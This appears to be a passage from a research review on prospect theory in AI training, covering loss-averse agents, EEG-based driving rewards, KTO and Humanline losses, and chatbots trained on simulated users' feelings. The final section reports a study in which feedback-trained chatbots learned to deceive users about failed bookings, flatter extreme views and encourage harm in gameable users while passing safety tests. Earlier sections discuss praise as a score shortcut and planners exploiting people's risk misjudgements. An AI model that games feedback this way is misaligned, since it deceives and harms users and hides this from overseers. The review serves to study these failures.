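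Adopting the whole theory also brings in its less helpful parts. The flattened curve makes an agent avoid risk when it expects gains but seek risk when it expects losses. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) demonstrates this with two simple choices, in which the trained agent took the safe option when both options offered gains and the risky one when both meant losses. With an exponent of 0.88, an agent would rather take a 50% chance of losing $105 than a certain loss of $50, even though the gamble loses $2.50 more on average. A delivery robot that counted lateness as a loss might take more chances in a crowd as it fell behind schedule. If a designer only wants protection from disasters, a direct penalty for the worst outcomes is easier to justify.

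Nizri and colleagues try to correct people's bias. Their system reports a probability, and a person decides what to do with it. They first calibrated a neural network so that, for example, it rained after about 80% of its 80% forecasts. They then inverted the weighting curve to display a number that people should treat as the true probability. With γ = 0.71, a true 80% has to be displayed as about 91%, but their approximate formula gives 94%.

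They tested this with 150 people who saw rain forecasts and 175 who saw predictions of whether borrowers would repay loans. Each person went through 20 cases with one of five systems: the original network, the calibrated network, either of these with the correction, or a control in which the outcomes were random. In the rain study, participants rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan study, they rated how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the prediction and could change their rating.

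Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely decisions followed the predictions. Calibration plus correction produced a higher correlation between decisions and predictions than every other system in the rain study. In the loan study, it beat every system except the uncalibrated network with the correction, where the difference was not significant. Although people's decisions followed the corrected predictions more closely, their stated trust didn't differ significantly between the systems, apart from the random one.

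A higher correlation doesn't show that people perceived the probabilities correctly or made better decisions. The correction pushes most numbers towards 0% or 100%, and more extreme numbers may produce clearer differences in people's ratings whether or not prospect theory is right. A stronger test would compare the correction with a differently shaped curve that exaggerates the probabilities just as much, and would measure how much money the loan officers made.

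The correction also raises an ethical problem because it gives people false numbers. For people to treat a true 5% chance as 5%, they have to be shown about 1.6%. If a patient were shown that figure for a serious side effect, anyone who used it in a calculation would understate the risk threefold. If tests showed that people weigh the risk more accurately when it is written as 5 patients out of 100, it would be more honest to show them the true figure in that form.

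The best approach also depends on which part of the theory explains the person's behavior. If someone hates losing $100 more than they enjoy gaining it, an assistant that invests their savings has some reason to respect that. Treating a 5% chance as 11% looks more like an error, and the person might thank the assistant for ignoring it.

### Selling to someone who misjudges risk

The driver who would accept a $40 late fee to avoid a 5% chance of a $500 fine would also pay $40 to insure against the fine. The rental company would pay out $25 on average and keep $15. A planner using the more accurate model could identify this opportunity, while one using the noisily rational model would predict little profit, because that model assumes people choose mostly by expected value.

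Lotteries can be much more profitable. Suppose a ticket has an expected prize of $1. If it offers a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000, the formulas predict that a person will pay up to about $1.50, even when the price counts as a loss. If it offers a one in a million chance of $1 million, they will pay more than $5. For a very small probability p, the decision weight is close to p^0.71, while the value of the prize grows with its size to the power of 0.88. Making the prize ten times larger and ten times less likely therefore multiplies the ticket's appeal by 10^(0.88 − 0.71), or about 1.5, and repeating this step increases the appeal without limit.

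*Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2012) proves that, under virtually all the versions of prospect theory that economists use, a firm that cares only about its average profit can extract as much expected value from consumers as it likes. *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer* (Liu, Miller and Psomas) likewise shows that a seller can design extreme lotteries that look attractive to a mildly optimistic buyer but cost the buyer an arbitrarily large amount on average.

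The prediction of unlimited profit is also a reason to doubt the model. Nobody estimated these curves from choices about one-in-a-trillion chances, and real customers might doubt that the seller could pay. A planner that offered such tickets would probably be exploiting an error in its model of humans. But the model may be right about ordinary lotteries and overpriced insurance, and there the customer loses money.

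Kwon and colleagues' robot had no reason to exploit its partner's misjudgments of risk, since the two were building the same tower. The danger arises when a system gets more reward if the person chooses badly. Such a system could increase its reward without lying, by choosing which gambles to offer or by describing a missed discount as a loss.

### Rewarding a car for feeling safe

A self-driving car can be safe and still frighten its passengers, so some researchers have tried to include people's reactions in its reward. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this with brain activity in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*. They recorded it with scalp electrodes while people drove in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning. They analysed data from 20 of the 32 people they recruited, leaving out those who felt motion sick or didn't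 engage with the task.

About 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected event, the recordings often show a positive peak called the P3. It was much larger when participants had to brake themselves than when an AI system did it for them. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict from images of the road whether a strong response would occur, and it was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The car could then learn in simulation without anyone wearing electrodes. Its reward at each step was

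r = −r_cog − 100·(collision) − ω·(standing still) + δ·r_gap

where r_cog is the predicted probability of a strong brain response, r_gap rewards a good following distance, and ω and δ are weights. The collision and standing-still terms are 1 when those things happen and 0 otherwise.

In the emergency-braking task, cars trained with this reward had an average driving score of 79 out of 100, compared with 16 for the standard version of the same learning algorithm. Cars trained with a reward fitted to three people's preferences between pairs of video clips averaged 66. The spreads around the two higher scores were 31 and 39 over only five training runs, so the brain-based reward may not be better than the preference-based one. In a left-turn task, the brain-based reward scored 57 and the standard algorithm 45, also with a lot of variation.

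The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions. No passengers rated the cars, so the study can't show that they felt safer. The P3 also responds to surprise and effort, so it isn't a direct measure of fear, and Zhuang and colleagues describe their term as a penalty for mental load or perceived difficulty. The strong responses came after the car in front braked, so the network may mostly have learned to recognise dangerous braking. Comparing the network with a hand-written penalty for the same situations would have shown whether the brain recordings added anything. The network also works only in the type of scene it was trained on. A car could score well by learning to produce views that the network rates as calm, even if a person would not be calm.

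Passengers' brain signals may be more relevant than drivers'. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports balanced accuracies of 95% for predicting risk and 85% for identifying danger when the decoder was fitted to a single person. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight. The paper calls for larger groups and more realistic live tests, and it doesn't use the signals as a reward.

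Asking people is simpler, but the timing of the question matters. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed short motorway clips to 2,164 people and collected 141,628 ratings of the most dangerous moment in each clip. To estimate how perceived risk rose and fell within the clips, they used the typical shape of continuous ratings that people had given with a handset in a driving simulator. On nine simulator events held back for testing, the estimates were typically off by 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Pupils widened about 0.4 seconds before the estimated risk rose, while heart rate lagged by 2.5 seconds. Neither response was reliably larger when the risk was greater.

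These differences would affect what a reward encourages. If a designer penalises only the worst moment of a trip, a car can follow a lorry uncomfortably closely for ten minutes with no extra penalty, as long as it avoids a sharp scare. If the designer adds up perceived risk over time, the car may cause a brief scare to end a long period of mild unease.

Perceived risk can also be inaccurate. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, drivers overestimate the risk from vehicles approaching on a collision course and underestimate the risk from vehicles in adjacent lanes. A car that minimised only perceived risk would leave too little room beside it, and its passengers wouldn't object. *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025) therefore recommends assessing objective and perceived risk together. A car's behaviour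 also affects people outside it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of a car that cuts in front of a slower one. The manoeuvre may be objectively safe but still alarm the people in the slower car. A reward based on the first car's own passengers would leave out those people's reactions.

Designers can reduce the harm from misjudged risk by giving human judgements less authority over safety. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) trains a merging car under a limit on safety costs and sets that limit according to the user's risk preference. If engineers also capped the limit, a nervous passenger could still make the car more careful, but a passenger who underestimated the danger couldn't raise the limit above the cap.

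## Loss aversion in the training of language models

Kwon and colleagues' robot used prospect theory to predict what its partner would do. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) built the theory into the training of chatbots. Its method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), is a *loss function*, a formula that training minimizes, like a reward with the sign reversed. It treats each answer as a gain or a loss for an imagined person whose value curve resembles Kahneman and Tversky's.

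Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. They then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers and adjust it further using feedback. Many methods for this last step learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where one answer has been judged better than the other. KTO needs only single answers marked good or bad, for example by a user's thumbs up or thumbs down. These are cheaper and faster to collect than pairs.

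### From a thumbs up to a value

KTO uses two copies of the model. Training changes one copy, the policy, while the other, the *reference model*, stays as it was at the start. The *implied reward* of an answer y to a prompt x is

r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π and π_ref are the probabilities of the answer under the policy and the reference model. If training has made an answer 7.4 times as likely, r is 2. If training has made it less likely, r is negative. The implied reward therefore measures how far training has moved the model, and not how much anyone liked the answer.

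KTO's reference point is z₀, the average implied reward of the policy's own answers. Generating new answers to compute it would be slow, so the program estimates z₀ by pairing each prompt with an answer to a different prompt and averaging the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, the program uses zero.

The value of an answer is then

v = λ_D·S(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is marked good

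v = λ_U·S(β(z₀ − r)) if the answer is marked bad

S is the sigmoid function that also appeared in the table-clearing arm's model of trust. The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to desirable and undesirable answers, and β, usually 0.1, sets how quickly the curve flattens. The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight for the answer's label, so reducing the loss means raising the values.

Suppose both weights are 1. Before training, the two copies are identical, so r and z₀ are both 0 and every answer has a value of 0.5. If training raises r to 15 for a good answer and z₀ to 5, the value rises to S(1), or 0.73. If r and z₀ both rose to 15, the value would stay at 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the model has to learn what makes an answer good, because raising rewards indiscriminately also raises the reference point.

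The curve is steepest at z₀. When r is 40 above or below z₀, the slope is about a fourteenth of its maximum. Answers that the model has already learned, or that are very hard for it to learn, therefore have almost no effect on training.

### A family of "human-aware" losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues define a wider class of *human-aware losses*. A loss belongs to it if it has the form

loss = average of a·v(r − r̄) + constant

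Here r is the implied reward, possibly rescaled, and the reference point r̄ is its average over a chosen set of answers. The function v can be any function that never decreases, and a is a non-zero number for each example.

The researchers prove that two established methods belong to this class. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers by raising the implied reward of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. PPO-Clip, the clipped form of Proximal Policy Optimization, makes high-scoring answers more likely but gives no extra credit once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio.

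In DPO, the reference point is the rejected answer's reward, and the value function v is log S, where S is the logistic function. Compared with a tie, v rises by 0.57 when the preferred answer's reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's (after scaling by β), and falls by 1.43 when it is 2 lower. DPO's standard formula therefore already contains a form of loss aversion.

The definition is loose, however. It doesn't require v to be steeper for losses or to flatten for large gains. To prove that PPO-Clip belongs to the class, Ethayarajh and colleagues mix the old and new versions of the model in exactly the proportions that make the reference point zero. They explain that "human-aware" is an analogy with "hardware-aware" and doesn't mean that a simple loss function is fully aware of human behaviour.

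"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tested whether it matters that a training method is human-aware. It used four methods to train seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. Two methods were human-aware: DPO and a version of PPO that learned from fixed data. A third added a good or bad marker to the training text, and the fourth combined a margin between good and bad answers with ordinary text prediction. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with answers from the dataset.

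The human-aware methods did at least as well as the others at every model size, but the differences were significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. Only the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models trained with human-aware losses won at least half of their comparisons. Since the four methods differ in many other ways, these results are weak evidence that the human-like features caused the advantage.

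The PPO version unexpectedly matched DPO on every model except the largest, even though its only rewards were +1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones. This suggested that simple good and bad labels might be enough, and KTO was the researchers' attempt to use them better.

### KTO against DPO

When the researchers first fine-tuned the models on good answers, KTO did about as well as DPO at all sizes from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without that step, KTO did better on the three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Part of KTO's advantage came from DPO's tendency to produce long, rambling answers when used alone, since GPT-4, which judged the answers, was instructed to consider conciseness.

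KTO also worked on very unbalanced data. The researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, raised λ_D to compensate, and still got better results than with DPO on the full data. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed every pair and 72% of the data. A Mistral model trained with KTO on the rest won 63% of its comparisons, against 60% for DPO on all the pairs. The difference is within the margin of error, so KTO roughly matched DPO with much less data.

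In a human evaluation from the same experiment, with KTO trained on all the answers, annotators preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's in 72.9% of 214 comparisons. They preferred the DPO model's answer to the dataset's in 62.1% of another 214, a significantly lower rate. This shows that people liked the answers, but not that their sense of good and bad text follows KTO's value curve.

Results from other groups are less favourable. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that KTO improved win rates only about half as much as DPO on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its own method beat KTO. It also points out that KTO doesn't fully optimise its stated loss, because training treats z₀ as a constant even though z₀ depends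 on the policy.

KTO's simpler data requirements remain a practical reason to use it. *ToolRec* (2026), which recommends queries to users of on-device assistants, cites this advantage. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to diffusion language models.

### Loss aversion is off by default

KTO's default weights for losses and gains are both 1, whereas Tversky and Kahneman estimated a ratio of 2.25 to 1, so KTO has no loss aversion unless the user adds it. Popular explanations can obscure this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a thumbs down should affect training more than a thumbs up, but then gives equal default weights.

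Ethayarajh and colleagues actually recommend leaning slightly the other way. After adjusting for the number of examples of each kind, they generally give good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. They tested several versions on a model called Zephyr, using grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a collection of hard reasoning tasks (BBH):

| Training method | GSM8K | BBH |
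|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, bad answers count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, good answers count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, log S instead of S | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight line instead of S | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Doubling the weight of bad answers, which is close to the estimate for human loss aversion, lowered both scores but slightly raised the score on a programming test, from 30.9 to 32.2. The researchers suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good outputs more than avoiding bad ones, and that loss aversion might help with tasks such as preventing toxic language.

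Giving extra weight to bad answers would also change how training treats answers that raters disagree about. With equal weights, training makes an answer more likely if more than half of its raters like it. If a thumbs down counted 2.25 times as much as a thumbs up, more than about 69% would have to like it. That might suit medical warnings, but it would discourage jokes and strong opinions that a sizeable minority dislikes.

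*MDP-GRPO* (2026) uses loss aversion to train models to follow several instructions at once, making violations count for more than equally large successes. The paper cites prospect theory, but it also gives an engineering reason, which is that the bias stabilises training when the answers in a group all receive similar scores.

### Humanline and distorted probabilities

KTO leaves out prospect theory's distortion of probabilities because people don't see the full range of answers a language model might give. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restored the distortion in *Humanline* to try to explain why *online* training, in which the model learns from fresh samples of its own answers, usually works better than *offline* training on a fixed dataset.

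They propose that people have an impression of what a model is likely to produce, and that training works best on answers drawn according to that impression. They prove that if two probability distributions are close enough, an imagined person's expected value is nearly the same under both. Fresh samples come from the current model, so they should match the person's impression better than answers from a weaker or stronger model. This last step depends on the assumption that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary outcomes.

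Liu and colleagues describe a procedure that imitates the distortion by rejecting tokens at random. It takes the ratio of a token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and compares this ratio with a random threshold. In a limiting case, the thresholds become fixed and the procedure becomes the clipping in PPO. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each according to how far it scores above the group's average, uses the same clipping. The researchers conclude that PPO and GRPO already imitate human perception to some extent.

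Their *humanline* versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO make two changes:

- **Syncing:** every k steps, the program copies the policy's weights into the reference model just before it updates the policy. The reference model therefore lags slightly behind the policy instead of staying fixed.
- **Clipping:** the program limits every token's probability ratio before it enters the loss. The range is 0.22 to 4.48, which is asymmetric around 1 but symmetric on a log scale, from −1.5 to 1.5.

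The main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 judged its answers against those of a stronger model, with a correction for length. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Loss | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |

Online training was 1.3 to 1.6 times as successful as offline training, and the humanline versions closed the gap. For GRPO, offline humanline training was also more than six times faster than online training. Syncing accounted for most of the improvement but didn't match online training on its own.

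Without the length correction, KTO won 14.1% of comparisons offline, 14.7% with humanline and 19.5% online, so most of the gap between offline and online training remained. The humanline model gave shorter answers in this experiment. When the training answers came from a different model, its answers were longer than those of the ordinary offline model, and the uncorrected win rate rose from 15.3% to 20.3%.

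Liu and colleagues stress that humanline can't make up for poor data. A low average log-probability of the training answers under the reference model, measured before training starts, is a useful warning sign. Training on the lowest quarter of the data by this measure gave significantly worse results. Results also depended on which model wrote the answers. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 66.5% with online DPO. With humanline DPO, it reached 67.5% when trained on answers from a smaller Gemma model but only 56.3% when trained on answers from Llama.

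In a mathematics experiment, a program rewarded a small Qwen model for correct and properly formatted answers. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse when it collected new samples every 64 steps than when it sampled online, even though the total amount of data was the same. With humanline, the model sampled every 64 steps matched the online one, with each solving 59.3% of the test problems. Syncing every step worked well for following instructions, but it made training collapse in mathematics, where the interval had to be raised to 12 to 24 steps.

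### Where is the person?

These results show that the formulas can be useful, but they are much weaker evidence that the formulas work because they resemble human psychology. People in the experiments behind prospect theory chose between sums of money that they could see, but the "outcome" in KTO and humanline is a log-probability ratio between two versions of a model, which a user reading the model's output doesn't know.

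KTO's value curve also differs from the one Tversky and Kahneman measured. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power curve because its exponent made training numerically unstable. On the human curve, doubling a gain nearly doubles its value. On KTO's curve with β = 0.1, doubling a gain from 40 to 80 adds only about 4% to its value, measured from the curve's level at the reference point. The human curve is therefore much closer to a straight line on each side of the reference point than KTO's curve is, yet the straight-line version scored only 6.1 on the reasoning tasks.

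Some of the psychology appears to justify a convenient calculation after the fact. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that mismatched pairs give a biased estimate of z₀. They add that a person's reference point would also be biased, because people overweight examples they have seen recently. But nobody measured that bias in users or checked whether it resembles the bias in the estimate.

The argument about clipping has a similar gap. The proof shows that one formula can produce both human probability distortion and clipping, but only at very different settings. Human distortion corresponds to random thresholds governed by a parameter between 0 and 1. At 0.71, the value from the rain-forecast study, 80% of the random factors that set the threshold would fall between 0.04 and 0.86 of the maximum. Clipping appears only as the relevant parameters grow towards infinity and the randomness vanishes.

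Clipping also depends on the ratio of a token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, when it should depend on the probability itself to match prospect theory. A token with a 0.1% chance under both models has a ratio of 1, so clipping leaves it alone, although prospect theory would weight a 0.1% chance as about 0.7%. A token whose probability rises from 10% to 50% has a ratio of 5, so clipping removes its effect on the update. Yet the researchers define tokens with extreme ratios as the extreme outcomes, which people are supposed to give extra weight.

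Syncing is just as hard to relate to a user. Liu and colleagues motivate it by saying that the standard for judging a model changes as the model changes, but users don't see the hundreds of intermediate versions. The best interval between syncs also depended on how stable training was.

The gains in mathematics are the clearest problem for the psychological explanation, because a program checks the answers and human utility seems irrelevant. Liu and colleagues reply that mathematical reasoning is still expressed in language, "a human abstraction". But everything a language model writes is in language, so this can't explain why this particular distortion of probability should help.

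Both papers acknowledge these limits. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text. Liu and colleagues say that prospect theory is not guaranteed to extend to language models, and that measuring how people perceive so many possible outputs is intractable. They accept the assumption because their main aim is to improve training.

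### Explanations that need no psychology

KTO's value curve is flat at both ends, which may explain some of its success. If someone mislabels a terrible answer as good, the model may keep assigning it a very low probability. DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, while KTO barely updates on an answer far below its reference point. This makes KTO less sensitive to labelling mistakes, although it may also fail to learn from rare but important examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues give this explanation, which would hold even if people had no such value curve.

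Jung and colleagues explain learning from thumbs up and thumbs down as training a classifier that uses the implied reward to tell good answers from bad ones. They prove that the classifier's loss is always higher than DPO's loss on the same pairs, so lowering it also limits DPO's loss. They improved the classifier by moving its dividing line to the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad answers. This gives a reason for having a reference point that doesn't depend on psychology. However, their proof uses log S, and in Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests that curve did worse than KTO's, so the classifier account is only a partial explanation.

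*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an account that fits KTO's curve more closely. With equal weights and equal numbers of good and bad examples, KTO trains the model to make S(β(r − z₀)) high on good answers and low on bad ones. The largest gap that any function between 0 and 1 can achieve between its average on good answers and its average on bad ones is the *total variation distance*, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The paper shows that KTO's loss estimates this distance. On this account, the sigmoid serves to keep the function between 0 and 1.

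In *f-GRPO and Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to automatically scored tasks by separating above-average answers from below-average ones. Their method improved on GRPO in mathematics without using a theory of human perception.

Other papers explain clipping similarly. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) found that without clipping, which prevents overly aggressive updates, training on slightly outdated samples collapsed early. *BAPO* (2025) found that older samples made GRPO less stable and caused it to clip more tokens. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), performance stayed stable when new samples were generated every 512 to 2,048 updates, but fell when one set of samples was used for all 4,096. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison with humanline's 64 steps, but they show that old samples can remain useful for many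 updates.

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) describes the method closest to humanline's token filtering. It selects tokens from an older version of the model that still count as samples from the current one. Between 80% and 95% of tokens passed, and the method improved accuracy for three training algorithms, even with 16 updates per batch of samples. Humanline instead selects tokens to match what people supposedly think the model will produce. Running both filters on the same data would help show whether modeling this human distortion adds any benefit.

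The existing ablations show only that some curves train better models than others. A more direct test of the psychological explanation would measure how much each rater dislikes a bad answer compared with how much they like a good one, then train some models with weights that match those measurements and others with weights that don't. If raters consistently preferred the models trained with their own weights, that would support the explanation.

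### When raters disagree

The choice of loss also affects whether the model follows the majority when raters disagree. Suppose 51% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives B twice the probability of A. With β = 0.1, the best policy under DPO still makes B about 1.3 times as likely as A. KTO with equal weights makes A relatively more likely with every update. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as an advantage when feedback is contradictory, but their proof requires equal weights, so it covers KTO only without loss aversion.

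They also acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. In this example, the push towards A weakens as training goes on but never reverses to preserve a share for the 49% who prefer B.

KTO doesn't predict how a particular user will react, so its value curve gives the model little information for steering anyone. The labels are easier to exploit, because a flattering answer that earns a thumbs up counts the same as a correct one. Ethayarajh and colleagues also raise a slower risk. People's preferences change with the models they use, so if many people use models trained to favour majority opinion, their preferences may become more alike. Later feedback would then seem to confirm that the majority was right.

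## Chatbots rewarded for a simulated user's feelings

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot to comfort people by rewarding it for the feelings of a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays a person with a problem and produces an emotion score after each of the chatbot's replies. KTO, by contrast, learns from a thumbs up without estimating what the user felt. In the notation used for the warehouse robot, RLVER's R_task is zero and R_human is the whole reward.

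### A persona, a hidden aim and a score

The simulator comes from SAGE, an earlier framework for testing chatbots' social skills. Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation, and a hidden intention that the chatbot has to work out. For example, a simulated user might ask for advice about a quarrel with a colleague but really want to hear that it wasn't their fault.

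After each reply, the simulator reasons about how this person would feel, writes down their private thoughts, and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. It then writes the person's next message to fit the new mood. The conversation ends when the person reaches their emotional goal, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The reward is

r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the final emotion score. A conversation that ends at 80 earns 0.8, even if the score dropped to 20 along the way.

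Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in emotion through written reasoning. That is weaker than verification in mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one. They also report that SAGE's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. This supports using the score to assess ordinary chatbots, but the correlation may not hold for a chatbot trained to raise the score.

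The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 500 scenarios. They compared PPO with GRPO, and also compared chatbots that reasoned privately before each reply with chatbots that answered directly. In the table, a conversation fails if the emotion score ends below 10.

| Model | Emotional support | Failed conversations | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
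| PPO, direct | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 |

The best version scored close to a much larger commercial model in emotional support but 21 points below it in everyday chat. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to the kind of conversation it was trained on. Its other abilities changed little. Its mathematics score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 and its instruction-following score from 70.4 to 68.6, while its programming score rose from 26.7 to 28.0.

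A more demanding simulated user made training less effective. This version accepted 33% of the chatbot's strategies instead of 52%, and was less open about its feelings and needs. Chatbots trained with it by PPO scored 66.4 with reasoning and 19.8 without. Even when tested with the demanding users, these chatbots scored 44.7 with reasoning and 25.9 without, while those trained with the easier users scored 59.6 and 47.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. Similarly, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found that training agents that use software tools on a customer's behalf with less forthcoming users did not by itself make them good at serving such users.

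The main weakness of the RLVER results is that the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the user in both training and testing. Such a test can't reveal the simulator's mistakes. The Oralytics simulator had the same problem because it shared its thresholds with the reward function. RLVER's main experiments included no real people, and another language model judged skills such as "empathic depth".

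After training, the chatbot also praised users more and showed deep empathy much more often, while still rarely giving advice. Wang and colleagues see this as genuine empathy, partly because the chatbot didn't raise its score just by writing longer replies. But praise can also be a shortcut to a higher score. The chatbot might praise a bad decision and make the simulated user feel better. If a real person wouldn't feel better, the chatbot is exploiting an error in the model. Even if a real person would, and the model is therefore right about the feeling, the reward doesn't reflect that the decision was bad.

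### Scoring a reply by where it leads

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also used a simulated user, but they kept a task reward and included the user's effort. Chatbot training usually scores one reply at a time, which gives a chatbot little reason to ask a question before answering. CollabLLM instead simulates several ways the conversation might continue after a reply, scores each one, and averages the scores. The score for a conversation is

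R = task success − min(λ·tokens, 1) + engagement

Task success compares the final result with a reference, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The token count covers the text the user has to read and write. If λ were 0.0001, a conversation of 3,000 tokens would reduce the reward by 0.3, and tokens beyond 10,000 would not reduce it further. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

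In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes code, assuming that the user wants to remove common words. The trained model first asks what the user needs. The original model's reply scores higher with a judge of immediate helpfulness. Both replies score zero on the task measure, because the code is wrong and the trained model hasn't written any yet. A reward calculated by looking two or three turns ahead strongly favours the question.

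Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. Compared with the same model prompted to ask questions, the model trained with online DPO was more accurate in mathematics (16.5%, up from 12.5%) and solved more programming problems (13%, up from 11%). The training also transferred to a separate set of questions, where the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. However, it also asked more unnecessary questions, answering only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

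Unlike RLVER, CollabLLM had a large test with real people. On Mechanical Turk, 201 participants each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM's users were 17.6% more satisfied than the original model's users and finished 10.4% faster. The time saved is important because tokens are a crude measure of effort, since a short question can take a lot of thought to answer. Some participants complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. The study tested the whole method, so it can't show how much the effort penalty contributed.

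### Finding the users who can be gamed

In the earlier example, a reward based on Bob's changing opinions favoured turning him into a conspiracy theorist. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real training leads to strategies like this. A chatbot talked to simulated users, received a thumbs up or down, and learned from the ratings with KTO. The updated chatbot then went through the same process again. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost all scenarios.

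Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

| Setting | What the chatbot learned | Type of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | To encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted support for it | Exploiting model error, because approval doesn't mean the user is better off |
| Booking a ticket | To claim that a failed booking had worked | Exploiting model error, because the user approves of a booking that doesn't exist |
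| Booking a ticket | To talk the user out of the trip | Steering, because the user no longer wants what the chatbot failed to provide |
| Advice on trying something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that the user went ahead | Steering, because the user's good experience raised later ratings |
| Political questions | To agree with even the most extreme views | Exploiting model error, because approval doesn't mean the answer is sound |

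The advice setting assumes that users who take the harmful action always have a good experience, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. It was also unrealistic for every user in the therapy setting to reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers mixed these "gameable" users with others who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave appropriately with everyone else.

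A calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 98% of users rate good advice +1 and harmful encouragement −1, while the other 2% rate good advice 0 and harmful encouragement +1. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets an average rating of 0.98, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement gets −0.96. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and gives each the response it prefers gets 1.00. Targeting the 2% doesn't lower the other users' ratings, and it raises the average so little that a developer might not notice.

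The chatbot used background information about each user to tell the groups apart. Gameable users had traits suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. In one demonstration, the same chatbot treated two users very differently, although they had almost identical histories and differed only in these traits. The traits didn't have to mention gullibility. A chatbot could presumably use any detail that correlates with how people rate it.

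The first remedy was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured. The tests were also poor at detecting the problem without the safety examples, since the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

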